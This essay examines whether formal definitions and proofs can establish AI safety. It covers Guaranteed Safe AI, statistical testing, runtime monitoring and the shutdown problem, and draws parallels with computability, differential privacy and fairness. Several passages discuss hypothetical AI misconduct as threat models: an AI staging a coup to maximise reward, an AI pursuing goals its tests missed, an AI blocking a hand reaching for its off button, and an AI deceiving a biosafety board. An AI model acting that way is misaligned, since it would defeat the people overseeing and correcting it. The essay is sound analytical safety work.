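Suppose a programmer defines "safe" to mean "never divides by zero" and proves in Lean that her program is safe. If she changes the name to "glorp" throughout, Lean will still accept the proof, because the theorem depends on the definition and not the name. But someone who reads only the headline would probably take "safe" to mean much more than that the program never divides by zero.

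Alex Turner, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about what he called power-seeking, thinks that much of the case for AI accident risk depends on subtle word games of this kind. He objects, for example, to the way people use "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that determines which behaviour the training algorithm strengthens. This definition doesn't imply that a capable AI would try to seize control of the number, but the word makes that seem natural because it suggests something the AI will want, as a dog wants a biscuit.

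Another researcher agreed that such names are misleading but denied that the case for accidents depends on them. He pointed to Ajeya Cotra's argument that an AI trained by reinforcement might eventually find that a coup maximises its reward. Turner replied that Cotra relied heavily on the word "reward", and that without it, it is harder to justify singling out this goal from the many others an AI might have learned. The other researcher answered that the argument would be just as good with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in place of "reward". They never agreed, but the substitution at least made clear what they disagreed about. Readers can check a theorem the same way, by replacing the name with its definition and seeing whether the conclusion still sounds important.

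"Guaranteed Safe AI" does not do well on this check, because substituting the definition turns "guaranteed safe" into something like "unlikely to enter the states we listed, if our model is right". Dickson thought its advocates were promising failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Ammann replied that they do not promise "100% safety", and that a limit on the risk also counts as a guarantee. Dickson's reading was understandable, since the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use does have a limit of zero at the top, though only relative to the world model. Even a commenter who works on the approach called the name a misnomer, because he sees the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

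Still, a bad name is a reason to rename the property and keep the theorem. Goertzel and Pitt, for example, renamed "aggregated" volition "blended" volition after finding that people took "aggregated" to mean an average of everyone's views.

### Trials instead of theorems

At the 2013 meeting, Amodei asked whether, since AGI is far more complex than a Mars rover, researchers should try harder to get formal proofs or move towards statistics. He thought Steinhardt favoured statistics and Yudkowsky favoured proofs, but Yudkowsky said he did not favour formal systems in their present form. Earlier, Steinhardt had suspected Yudkowsky of distrusting statistical guarantees altogether. Yudkowsky had answered that he trusted them to do "what the guarantee actually says", but doubted that they would hold more broadly.

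What such a guarantee says is easy to calculate. Suppose a system has a fixed but unknown chance p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value that would make such a run of successes only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Yudkowsky said he would trust the next trial to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, which is closer to a best estimate than to a 95% bound. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, gives a chance of 1 in 1,002.

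Yudkowsky wanted something closer to 99.99999% reliability. A tester needs about 30 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in ten million. At one trial per second this takes nearly a year, which is reasonable for a program that recognises handwriting but hopeless for a system that might cause a disaster in any trial.

Yudkowsky worried mainly that the future would not resemble the tests. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because this is its only way of making them smile. It passes thousands of tests, but once it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything with tiny smiley faces. The AI's goal has been the same all along, and the programmers misunderstood it.

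Suppose one test in 10,000 gives the AI a way of producing smiles without happiness. Someone who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing this (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). The 0.3% bound remains correct for the mixture of situations in the tests, but it doesn't apply to an AI that faces the rare situation every day.

Steinhardt and Amodei thought the example far-fetched. The world changes all the time, they said, and an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of an AI's beliefs. If it believes that things fall upwards, its predictions go wrong and it can correct the belief. But if a tenth of its goals are wrong, no failed prediction reveals the error. Although an AI has to work to be safe, he said, it can work without being safe. Today's chatbots can explain the difference between happiness and a smile, so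 Yudkowsky was right that an AI could understand it. But for the reason he gave, tests may not show whether an AI would act on that understanding.

The same argument counts against many proofs. A theorem about how an AI affects people assumes a model of those people, and the model may go out of date just as the tests do. Yudkowsky said that formal logic suits transistors but not the outside world, and that he wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning, with probabilities for everything else. Muehlhauser added that engineers who send a robot to Mars combine proofs about some parts with tests of others and spare hardware. Steinhardt doubted that the comparison would carry over to more complicated places, because in space "there's not that much stuff."

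By the end, the two sides disagreed less about whether to use statistics than about what to work on. MIRI had put much of its effort into the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an AI that relies on its successor's proofs. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered this a real barrier to safe AI, but Yudkowsky said that future AI designs might never run into it, or that it might have a very simple solution. He valued the problem because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on" it, and he found it extremely hard to extract such problems from the subject as a whole.

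Steinhardt was much more excited by the question of how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn what people want it to value. He admitted that he could not state this question in formal mathematics. Yudkowsky had similar problems on his own list, but none was as crisp as the Löbian obstacle.

This may be the most worrying part of the transcript for anyone who thinks formal work keeps the field practical. If researchers choose problems because they can state them exactly, they may spend years on whatever is easiest to state. Yudkowsky defended work on the Löbian obstacle as a way to begin studying how an AI reasons about itself. He accepted that the work might teach them nothing about this, which he called "kind of sad but still plausible".

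### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs by searching for inputs that break them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) describes a gap at each step from the properties people want to the specification, the program and reality. He told advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI that they had not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now had to convince him that their world model matched the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

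Dickson illustrated the gap with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. They did not prove that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

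Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove that a new virus is harmless by simulating its effects on a person.

Ammann replied that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as everything it implies is true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is less informative than one that predicts 37.2, but it is much more likely to be right, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't. For viruses, Ammann would check whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell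 by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. This avoids simulating the whole body, because a virus has to enter cells to infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is too hard for current technology.

Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment under Ammann's response. Hatfield-Dodds had complained that checking whether DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never intended the DNA synthesiser to do this check. Instead, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those.

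Ammann and Omohundro, who both defend formal methods, replaced "safe DNA" with very different conditions. Ammann's covers only infection by viruses, so it would allow the gene for a bacterial toxin, which can kill without a virus. Omohundro's covers any danger the board thinks of, but the board decides without a proof. Both conditions move the problem, as Hatfield-Dodds complained. But the permitted list is an improvement, because an AI trying to get a dangerous sequence would have to deceive a board of experts who can take their time, whereas a machine without the list would print whatever anyone ordered.

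The cost of a mistake in the model can be surprisingly large. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, provided the world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out some route to harm, and that if it does, the chance of harm is 10%. The total risk is then at most

0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. This is roughly 2,000 times the proved bound, and a better proof would hardly change it.

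| Change to the example | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.2% |
| The verifier proves a bound of one in a billion | 0.2% |
| The chance of a missing route falls from 2% to 1% | 0.1% |
| A monitor prevents nine in ten of the harms that the model misses | 0.02% |

To get the total down to one in 100,000 without a monitor, the modellers would have to leave out a route less than once in 11,000 attempts. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that. People can guess at the 2%, but they can't derive it from a theorem.

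Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of monitoring an AI while it runs, but remarked that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. But if the guarantee depends on a model, the example suggests that monitoring may be more useful than a stronger proof. Ammann also described a way to make the proof easier by pairing a capable but untrusted controller with a simple backup. In a car, the backup might only brake. Before each step, the verifier checks that the backup could still stop the car safely a couple of steps later, and if not, the backup takes over. Nobody has to define safe driving as a whole. However, the method needs a safe state to return to, and a chatbot can't take back a message that someone has already read.

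Short-term checks are also the ones people use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of agents built on language models, found that monitoring during operation was the only kind of verification with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees cover one step or a few. In one of those studies, a system blocked most individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably finish their tasks safely. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's flight and a monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer may be stranded even if the monitor was right to block it.

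The best reply to Hatfield-Dodds is that his own method has the same weakness. If nobody thinks of a route to harm, it will be missing from a list of threats just as it would be from a world model. A formal model at least has its assumptions written down, as Ammann points out. In some fields, engineers can also make the world fit the model. Omohundro's example is chip design, where engineers follow strict rules so that the finished chip behaves as the mathematics predicts. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) cautions that a formal model of a chip helps only as far as it represents the manufactured chip. An AI can also learn a world model from data, but then someone has to check it against reality.

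Hatfield-Dodds also complained, under Ammann's response, that advocates talk about closed and well-understood domains when arguing that their plans are feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that the plans are important. He admitted that the two arguments often came from different people. Ammann connects them by arguing that verified software for power and water systems would leave a hostile AI with fewer things to attack. That is a good reason to verify the software, but protecting these systems is a much more modest aim than proving an AI safe. Hatfield-Dodds called the larger plan "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong.

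### Telling progress from word games

Towards the end of the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky asked the others to describe an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to prevent people from shutting it down. Steinhardt proposed defining it as a program that reads an input of 0 or 1 every thousand instructions or so, and stops if it reads a 1. He thought one could modify any algorithm to do this while making it at most twice as slow.

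Yudkowsky found this uninteresting. The mind running on the machine would not share the machine's property, and would build itself another machine without it as soon as it could. Steinhardt's definition was exact, and engineers could easily meet it. But any algorithm can meet it, so we can't infer anything about what an AI will try to do from the fact that it does. A definition of a safe kind of mind has to rule out some minds that we could build. It also has to allow some useful ones, or we will be left with the machine that does nothing.

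In Steinhardt's revised proposal, the AI should pursue its goal as well as it can while always keeping the rule that it stops when it reads a 1. This definition does cover the AI's choices. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the AI saw someone reaching for the button, and Steinhardt agreed that it would put a hand in the way. The AI would still be keeping the rule, because the input would never become 1. A good definition also has to work in cases its author did not have in mind.

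Failing such a test can still be useful. The hand example made it clearer that the AI's attitude to the button mattered as much as its response to the signal. Yudkowsky added that the AI should protect itself from a falling meteorite but not from a programmer, and any future definition would have to allow for that difference. The discussion would have become a word game if Steinhardt had insisted that his AI was "shutdownable" by definition despite the hand example, or if Yudkowsky had rejected every proposal without being able to say what was wrong with it.

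A definition can survive objections by being empty, so surviving them is not enough. Suppose someone defines an aligned AI as one that does at least as much good as any other AI could, and then proves that no AI does more good than an aligned one. This theorem has no counterexamples, but it only repeats the definition. Legg's proofs about prediction do more than repeat a definition, even though he used them to argue that mathematics has limits. He gave the vague idea of a powerful predictor an exact meaning that did not mention complexity. He then proved that powerful predictors must be complex, and that beyond a certain point nobody can prove they are powerful.

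In less obvious cases, the result may be hidden in an assumption instead of the definition. One way to find out is to remove the assumptions one at a time and see which ones the proof needs. If the only one it needs is nearly the same as the conclusion, the theorem has added very little. A new conclusion can also help check the definition. Someone who proved that every "safe" system would ignore a person calling for help would know that she had defined the wrong thing, which she might not have noticed without the proof.

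## Informal ideas that were given exact definitions: computation, privacy and fairness

Researchers in several fields have tried to give vague words exact definitions. In the 1930s logicians defined what it means to compute something, and few people now dispute the definition. In 2006 computer scientists defined a kind of privacy that is useful in practice, although it covers less than the everyday word. Researchers who tried to define fairness for programs that make predictions about people produced several reasonable definitions and proved that they conflict.

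### Carnap's criteria and Waismann's doubt

Carnap thought the new concept in an explication should be exact, similar enough to the old one to replace it, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or proving theorems) and otherwise as simple as possible. He treated all four as matters of degree, and would give up some similarity for more fruitfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the example of whales, which biologists stopped calling fish because a category that excluded them was more useful for research. Giving up similarity is dangerous with a word like "safe", because theorems might be easier to prove if we counted a few clear disasters as safe, even though nobody would want the resulting theorems.

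Trying to define a word can also reveal that it has two meanings. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that some plausible principles about when evidence "confirms" a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap attributed this result to an ambiguity in "confirms". Evidence E can make a hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold, or more probable than before, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A positive test that raises a patient's chance of having a rare disease from 1% to 10% makes the disease more probable but leaves it improbable. Some of Hempel's principles suit one meaning and some the other, so the absurd result no longer follows once each meaning has its own definition.

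The philosopher Peter Strawson made a general form of the complaint about word games. He objected that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving the philosophical problem about it. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a problem that vanishes when we state it exactly was never a real one. That may be true of Hempel's paradox. But if someone fears that an AI will harm her, defining "harm" won't make her problem go away.

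Carnap also thought that no explication is simply correct. We can only ask whether it suits a purpose, and we have to ask this in a language other than the explication's own. If he was right, no proof inside a formal system can show that the system's definition of "safe" is adequate.

In 1945 Friedrich Waismann suggested that however carefully we define any word, a case may turn up that the definition doesn't settle. He called this "open texture". *Why Open Texture?*, by Imocrante and Zanetti, gives the example of "cat", whose definition leaves open whether a giant cat is still a cat. "Mother" once seemed clear enough, but now one woman can provide the egg, another can carry the child and a third can bring it up. Such cases are usually unexpected, unlike the borderline cases of "tall", which we can identify in advance.

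*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The difference matters for AI because more tests may show what a system will do, but not whether to call that behaviour manipulation.

Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, argues that some mathematical terms have had open texture, contrary to what Waismann believed. One of his examples is "polyhedron", whose history Imre Lakatos retold in *Proofs and Refutations*. Leonhard Euler had noticed that if a solid has V corners, E edges and F flat faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians had been proving theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without having to decide whether a picture frame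 is one.

Some mathematicians then refused to count the frame as a polyhedron. Others restricted Euler's formula to simple convex solids, or looked for a more general formula that also covered frames. Shapiro thinks they learned a lot about geometry from the dispute. So a word with open texture can appear in good proofs, and an unexpected case can lead to a better definition, although in this example the unexpected case did no harm while mathematicians decided how to handle it.

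### What a clerk can compute

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. If someone had found one, people would have recognised it as a procedure without a definition. But a proof that no such procedure exists has to cover all possible procedures, so it requires a definition of what counts as one.

In 1936, Alonzo Church proposed a definition of the functions that a person can calculate by following rules, an idea he called "somewhat vague". He defined them as the recursive functions, whose values one can work out from certain systems of equations. His claim that the two classes of functions are the same later became known as Church's thesis. According to *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008), Emil Post complained that Church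 had hidden a discovery about the limits of human mathematicians behind a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

Alan Turing gave a much better argument in the same year. A "computer" at that time was usually a person who did calculations, and Turing asked what such a clerk needs. Her paper can be a one-dimensional tape divided into squares. She needs only finitely many symbols, because some of an infinite number would be too similar to tell apart. She can always write a sequence of symbols instead, as we write 17 with two digits. She also needs only finitely many "states of mind", because she can write down anything more complicated. She can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and what she does next depends only on the symbols she sees and her state of mind.

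A simple machine can then imitate her. It has a finite table that lists, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, for example, it moves right until it reaches a blank square, writes a stroke there and stops.

Turing did not think he had given a proof. The logician Moschovakis quotes Turing's remark that such arguments are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition". But Turing's arguments persuaded Kurt Gödel, who had doubted Church's earlier proposal, and Robin Gandy later called Turing's analysis an "outline of a proof".

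Turing's machines compute exactly the functions that Church had defined, and so do the systems that Post and others proposed. Two systems compute the same functions if each can imitate the other. A Turing machine can hold a set of equations on its tape and apply them one substitution at a time. In the other direction, a single number can encode everything on the tape, and equations can describe how that number changes at each step.

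This agreement shows that the class of functions does not depend on details such as the tape. Dershowitz and Gurevich consider the agreement weak evidence that the class is the right one, because all the definitions might leave out the same thing. The logician Georg Kreisel asked, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" Logicians had made a similar mistake before. Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions in 1923. Roughly, a program for such a function may repeat a step only if the number of repetitions is fixed before they start. For some time people thought these were the only computable functions, but in 1928 Ackermann found a computable function that was not primitive recursive.

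There is also a short proof that such functions exist. Every primitive recursive function has a finite definition, so a clerk could list the definitions of those that take a single number as input, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Now let

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

The clerk can compute g(n) by looking up the nth definition, applying it to n and adding one. But g differs from every function fₙ on the list, because g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. So g is computable but not primitive recursive.

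Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, offers this proof as a counterexample to the claim that nobody can prove anything about an informal idea like computability, and he seems to be right. The proof only needs us to agree that the clerk could compute g, so it does not need a definition of "computable". The same argument does not refute Church's thesis, because some Turing machines never stop. If machine number k computes g, then g(k) would have to equal g(k) + 1. This is impossible if g(k) is a number, but there is no contradiction if the machine runs forever on the input k.

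Dershowitz and Gurevich went further and derived Church's thesis from four postulates about algorithms.

| Postulate | Example of what it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| An algorithm goes through separate states, and each state determines the next | Continuous processes, or rolling dice |
| Each state is a mathematical structure, and nothing but the structure matters | Steps that depend on the thickness of the paper |
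| A fixed, finite description governs every step, so a step examines only a limited part of the state | Searching an unlimited amount of data in one step |
| Only undeniably computable operations are available at the start | A built-in oracle that knows which equations have whole-number solutions |

Their proof relies on an earlier theorem about "abstract state machines", a very general kind of program that Gurevich had defined. The theorem shows that if an algorithm satisfies the first three postulates, some abstract state machine can imitate it step by step. Each step uses a limited number of the operations available at the start. For algorithms on numbers, the fourth postulate ensures that these operations are recursive, so one can write an interpreter for the machine using only recursive functions. Any function from numbers to numbers that the algorithm computes is therefore recursive.

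The proof still depends on intuition, but it divides that intuition into four postulates that people can examine separately. Anyone who believes in a computable function that isn't recursive has to reject at least one of them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, claimed that a person can reason effectively without following a method that one could program into a Turing machine. The postulates don't cover programs that interact with their surroundings as they run, which include most of today's AI agents. Dershowitz and Gurevich say these programs require further postulates.

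Turing's definition does not exactly match ordinary usage. It counts Ackermann's function as computable, although calculating it for the inputs 5 and 5 would need more particles than the universe contains. Some early critics rejected Church's thesis for such reasons. Shapiro concludes that in the early 1930s it was still unsettled whether "computable" meant computable in practice. Logicians chose to ignore practical limits and got a better theory, much as biologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish. An engineer who wants to know whether a program will finish by a deadline needs a different definition.

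### Kreisel's squeezing argument

In a 1965 talk in London, Kreisel tried to prove that the informal idea of logical validity coincides exactly with a formal one. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) reconstructs his argument, which may be the best example of a rigorous result about an informal idea.

A sentence is logically valid if it is true because of its form, whatever its non-logical words mean. "If every A is a B, and something is an A, then something is a B" is valid whether the As are whales or prime numbers. Kreisel expressed this informal idea as truth in all structures, where a structure is a collection of things with an interpretation of words like A and B.

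The textbook definition is narrower, because it covers only structures whose objects form a set. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too big to be sets. So a sentence might be true in every structure the definition covers but false in some larger structure, in which case it would meet the definition without being valid.

Kreisel ruled this out for first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over things but not over properties of things. Take any first-order sentence:

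1. If the sentence is provable, it is informally valid. The axioms are true in all structures, and the rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood.
2. If it is informally valid, it is true in every structure that the textbook considers, because those are structures too.
3. If it is true in every structure that the textbook considers, it is provable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

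These steps form a circle, so a sentence that has any one of the three properties has the other two. The troublesome sentence therefore cannot exist. If a sentence is true in every set-sized structure, then by step 3 it is provable, and by step 1 it is true in all structures, however big. This is called the "squeezing argument" because it traps the informal idea between two formal ones that turn out to be the same.

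Gödel's theorem is the only difficult part, but it relates two formal ideas. Only steps 1 and 2 connect them to the informal idea. *From foundations to applications* (2026) describes these two premises as philosophical or conceptual. They are persuasive because they assume so little. Step 2 assumes only that logic applies to sets. Smith shows that an even weaker assumption is enough, because any unprovable sentence is false in some structure made of natural numbers. So we can make the argument without deciding how many sets there are.

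Gödel's completeness theorem requires only weak assumptions. Logicians have shown that, given some weak axioms about numbers and computable sets, the theorem is equivalent to the statement that every infinite tree that never splits into more than two branches at a time contains an infinite path.

Step 1 is easier to dispute. Intuitionists reject some rules of classical logic, so they would not accept this step for the usual proof system. They could try the same argument with their own rules and their own idea of validity, but they might get a different set of valid sentences. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes raise a related worry about the formal structures. Logicians have proposed several kinds of structure for Aristotle's logic, and without criteria for choosing among them, it is less clear that a squeezing argument shows that the informal idea matches the formal one.

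Kreisel argued against the view that informal validity, which he called *Val*, is so vague that it is "absurd to ask for a proof" relating it to something precise. He agreed that we know more about validity after the argument, "but that doesn't mean that *Val* was vague before".

Smith thinks the argument shows less than some of its admirers have claimed. Ordinary ideas about what follows from what are a jumble, and they don't settle whether "the cup contains some H₂O molecules" follows from "the cup contains some water", or whether everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians first have to decide that they mean truth in all structures, and they could reasonably have decided otherwise. The squeeze can begin only after this informal tidying. Surprisingly, the mathematics then determines the rest, even though terms like "structure" are still rather vague.

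Computability needs similar tidying, because we have to decide whether to ignore limits on time and paper. Smith (2010) argues in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* that once this is decided, one can informally prove Church's thesis, though he admits that this is a minority view.

The squeeze fails for most vague words. For example, every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, but some men over five feet are not over seven feet. The squeeze also fails for second-order logic, in which "every" can range over properties, because every sound proof system for it misses some valid sentences. Sufficient and necessary conditions are usually easy to find, but the squeeze also needs a proof that they are equivalent, and Gödel had already proved this for Kreisel's two conditions.

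### Privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius suggested a strict standard for privacy, under which access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose a woman keeps her height secret, but an acquaintance knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The acquaintance can then work out her height from a table of average heights, even if the table contains no data about her.

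In the same year Dwork and three colleagues introduced a standard that people could meet, called differential privacy. It requires a published result to be almost equally likely whatever any one person's record contains. More exactly, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

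If ε is 0, one person's record makes no difference, and the results are useless. Larger values allow more accurate results but give less protection.

Randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, shows how this works. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses it again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A cheat says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3, as it is for the answer "no", so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

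This limits what anyone, however clever, can learn from her answer. If her employer thought there was a 10% chance that she had cheated, the odds were 1 to 9. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 9, which is a chance of 25%.

The researcher can still estimate the total. If a proportion p of people have cheated, the expected proportion of "yes" answers is

q = (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2, so p = 2q − 1/2.

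If 350 people in a random sample of 1,000 say "yes", she estimates that 20% have cheated. The coins make the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered truthfully, and she would need nearly six times as many people to match that precision.

Differential privacy does well on Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness. One can prove from its definition that the values of ε add up when the same people take part in several surveys. If the researcher asks the same question ten times and each person uses fresh coins, a cheat is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely as an honest taxpayer to answer "yes" every time. A promise of a small ε per day can therefore allow a large total ε over time. The guarantee also holds regardless of what an attacker knows or how much computing power he has, whereas cryptographic definitions of security usually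 assume limited computing power.

But the definition leaves a lot unprotected. If a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums. The increase harms him, but it would have happened whether or not he took part in the study, so it does not count as a loss of privacy. A secret that five members of a family share may get only a fifth of the protection, because all five records reveal it. And if a company collects the true answers and adds the randomness later, people have to trust it with their answers in the meantime.

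The definition also doesn't specify which ε to choose. For the 2020 census data that American states use to draw voting districts, the Census Bureau used a slightly relaxed version of the definition with a total ε of about 19.6. Since e^19.6 is more than 300 million, the formal limit by itself guarantees very little. The real protection may be much better, because the limit describes the worst case. But someone told only that the data are "differentially private" might assume they are as well protected as the answers to a single coin-tossing survey.

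### Fairness

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two sides had different but reasonable ideas of fairness, and both could be right about the figures.

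Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in a 2017 paper. Suppose a program flags some people as likely to reoffend. Its precision, v, is the proportion of flagged people who do reoffend. Its miss rate, m, is the proportion of reoffenders that it fails to flag. The false positive rate is the proportion of people who don't reoffend but get flagged anyway. If a proportion p of the group reoffends (the base rate), then

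false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have different base rates, a program with the same precision and the same miss rate in both must have different false positive rates, unless it makes no false accusations or catches nobody. For example, if two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, a program with 80% precision and a 20% miss rate in each will wrongly flag 100 of the 500 people it should not flag in the first group (20%), and 40 of the 800 in the second (5%).

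| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the program flags (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| All the people it flags (so that 80% are reoffenders) | 500 | 200 |
| People it flags wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If a judge requires a false positive rate of 20% in both groups and keeps the miss rate at 20%, the program has to flag 160 innocent people in group B along with 160 reoffenders. A flagged person then has an 80% chance of reoffending in group A but only a 50% chance in group B, which is the kind of inequality Northpointe said its program avoided.

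Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem in 2016 for programs that give each person a probability, such as a 30% chance of reoffending. They considered three requirements. In each group, about 30% of the people given a 30% chance should reoffend, and likewise for every other probability. The average probability given to people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average given to people who don't.

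Call the average score x for people who reoffend and y for people who don't. If the scores are accurate in the sense of the 30% example, the average score for a whole group must equal its base rate p. Therefore

p = px + (1 − p)y, or y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

If the groups have different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them, but x and y must be the same. This is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the program gives a score of 100% to everyone who will reoffend and 0% to everyone who won't. With imperfect predictions and different base rates, no program can satisfy all three requirements.

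These theorems show that better programming cannot remove the conflict between the requirements as long as the predictions are imperfect, although they do not settle which requirement a court should drop. They also pass the test of replacing a name with its definition, since the conflict is just as troubling if we never use the word "fair". Once the theorems were proved, the two sides could argue about whether it is worse to jail people unnecessarily or to let a score mean different things for different groups, instead of suspecting each other of getting the statistics wrong.

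The formulas take the base rates as given, so a definition can again miss what people care about. Courts have records of arrests, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's. A program could then meet a formal requirement on the recorded data without meeting it for the actual people.

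### Whether "safe" is like "computable"

Logicians succeeded with computation and validity partly because people already agreed on a lot. People could recognise a clerk following rules, and they accepted principles such as that a clerk can still carry out a few simple steps in a row. The definitions also covered very little of the world. Turing needed only symbols, paper and a few facts about clerks, and didn't have to predict what would happen after the clerk handed in her answer. Dwork and her colleagues similarly defined privacy by how much a result can depend on one person's record, and left out what people later do with the result.

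We also agree about many clear cases of "safe". An AI that releases a deadly virus is not safe, and a calculator without an internet connection usually is. But it is hard to find general principles about safety that are both true and useful. Valid steps of reasoning remain valid when we put them together, and losses of differential privacy add up in a known way. It is harder to predict whether a combination of systems is safe from the safety of each one. Suppose one chatbot will explain how a lock works but won't discuss anybody's whereabouts, and another will tell you when your neighbour is on holiday but won't discuss locks. A burglar can use both, even though each may be fairly harmless alone.

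A squeezing argument for "safe" would need a sufficient condition and a necessary condition that are equivalent. An AI is presumably safe if it can never affect anything outside its own sealed computer. If it is safe, it presumably won't kill everyone within a year. Nearly every system that anyone wants to build lies between these two conditions. We could move them closer by adding requirements, but nobody has anything like Gödel's completeness theorem to prove them equivalent. Open texture makes this harder, because a more capable AI can do things that nobody considered when writing the definition.

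"Aligned" may turn out to be more like "fair" than like "computable", because it covers several aims that can conflict. People want an assistant to do what they ask, to tell them the truth and to look after their interests, and a request for a comforting lie can set these aims against each other. Defining each aim exactly might let us prove which combinations are possible, which would be useful even if nobody agreed on a single definition of "aligned". Narrower properties, such as never sending data to an address outside a given list, are much closer to computation as Turing studied it, because they concern what a program does with symbols.

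In *Challenges and examples of rigorous deductive reasoning about socially-relevant issues*, Wehr (2014) suggests a way to prove things without defining every term first. Whoever writes the proof attaches a note to each symbol, explaining roughly what it means in ordinary English. A vague symbol may have many acceptable interpretations, and the writer states only as many axioms as the proof needs. If a critic can't tell whether to accept an axiom because a word in it is too unclear, the writer has to sharpen that word. This resembles how mathematicians refined the definition of "polyhedron", except that critics can object to an unclear word without first finding a counterexample such as the picture frame.

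Wehr tried this on a dispute about gender bias in admissions at Berkeley, and on a Canadian murder case in which the prosecution had relied on hairs found in a newspaper. He proved from stated assumptions that the hairs did not count as evidence of guilt. He admitted that the assumptions were not completely easy to accept, but challenged anyone to derive a strong version of the opposite conclusion from equally plausible ones. Someone could argue about an AI's safety in the same way. But Wehr warns that a question about a vague concept may have different answers depending on how the concept is made precise, so one careful author could validly prove that a system is safe and another that it isn't.

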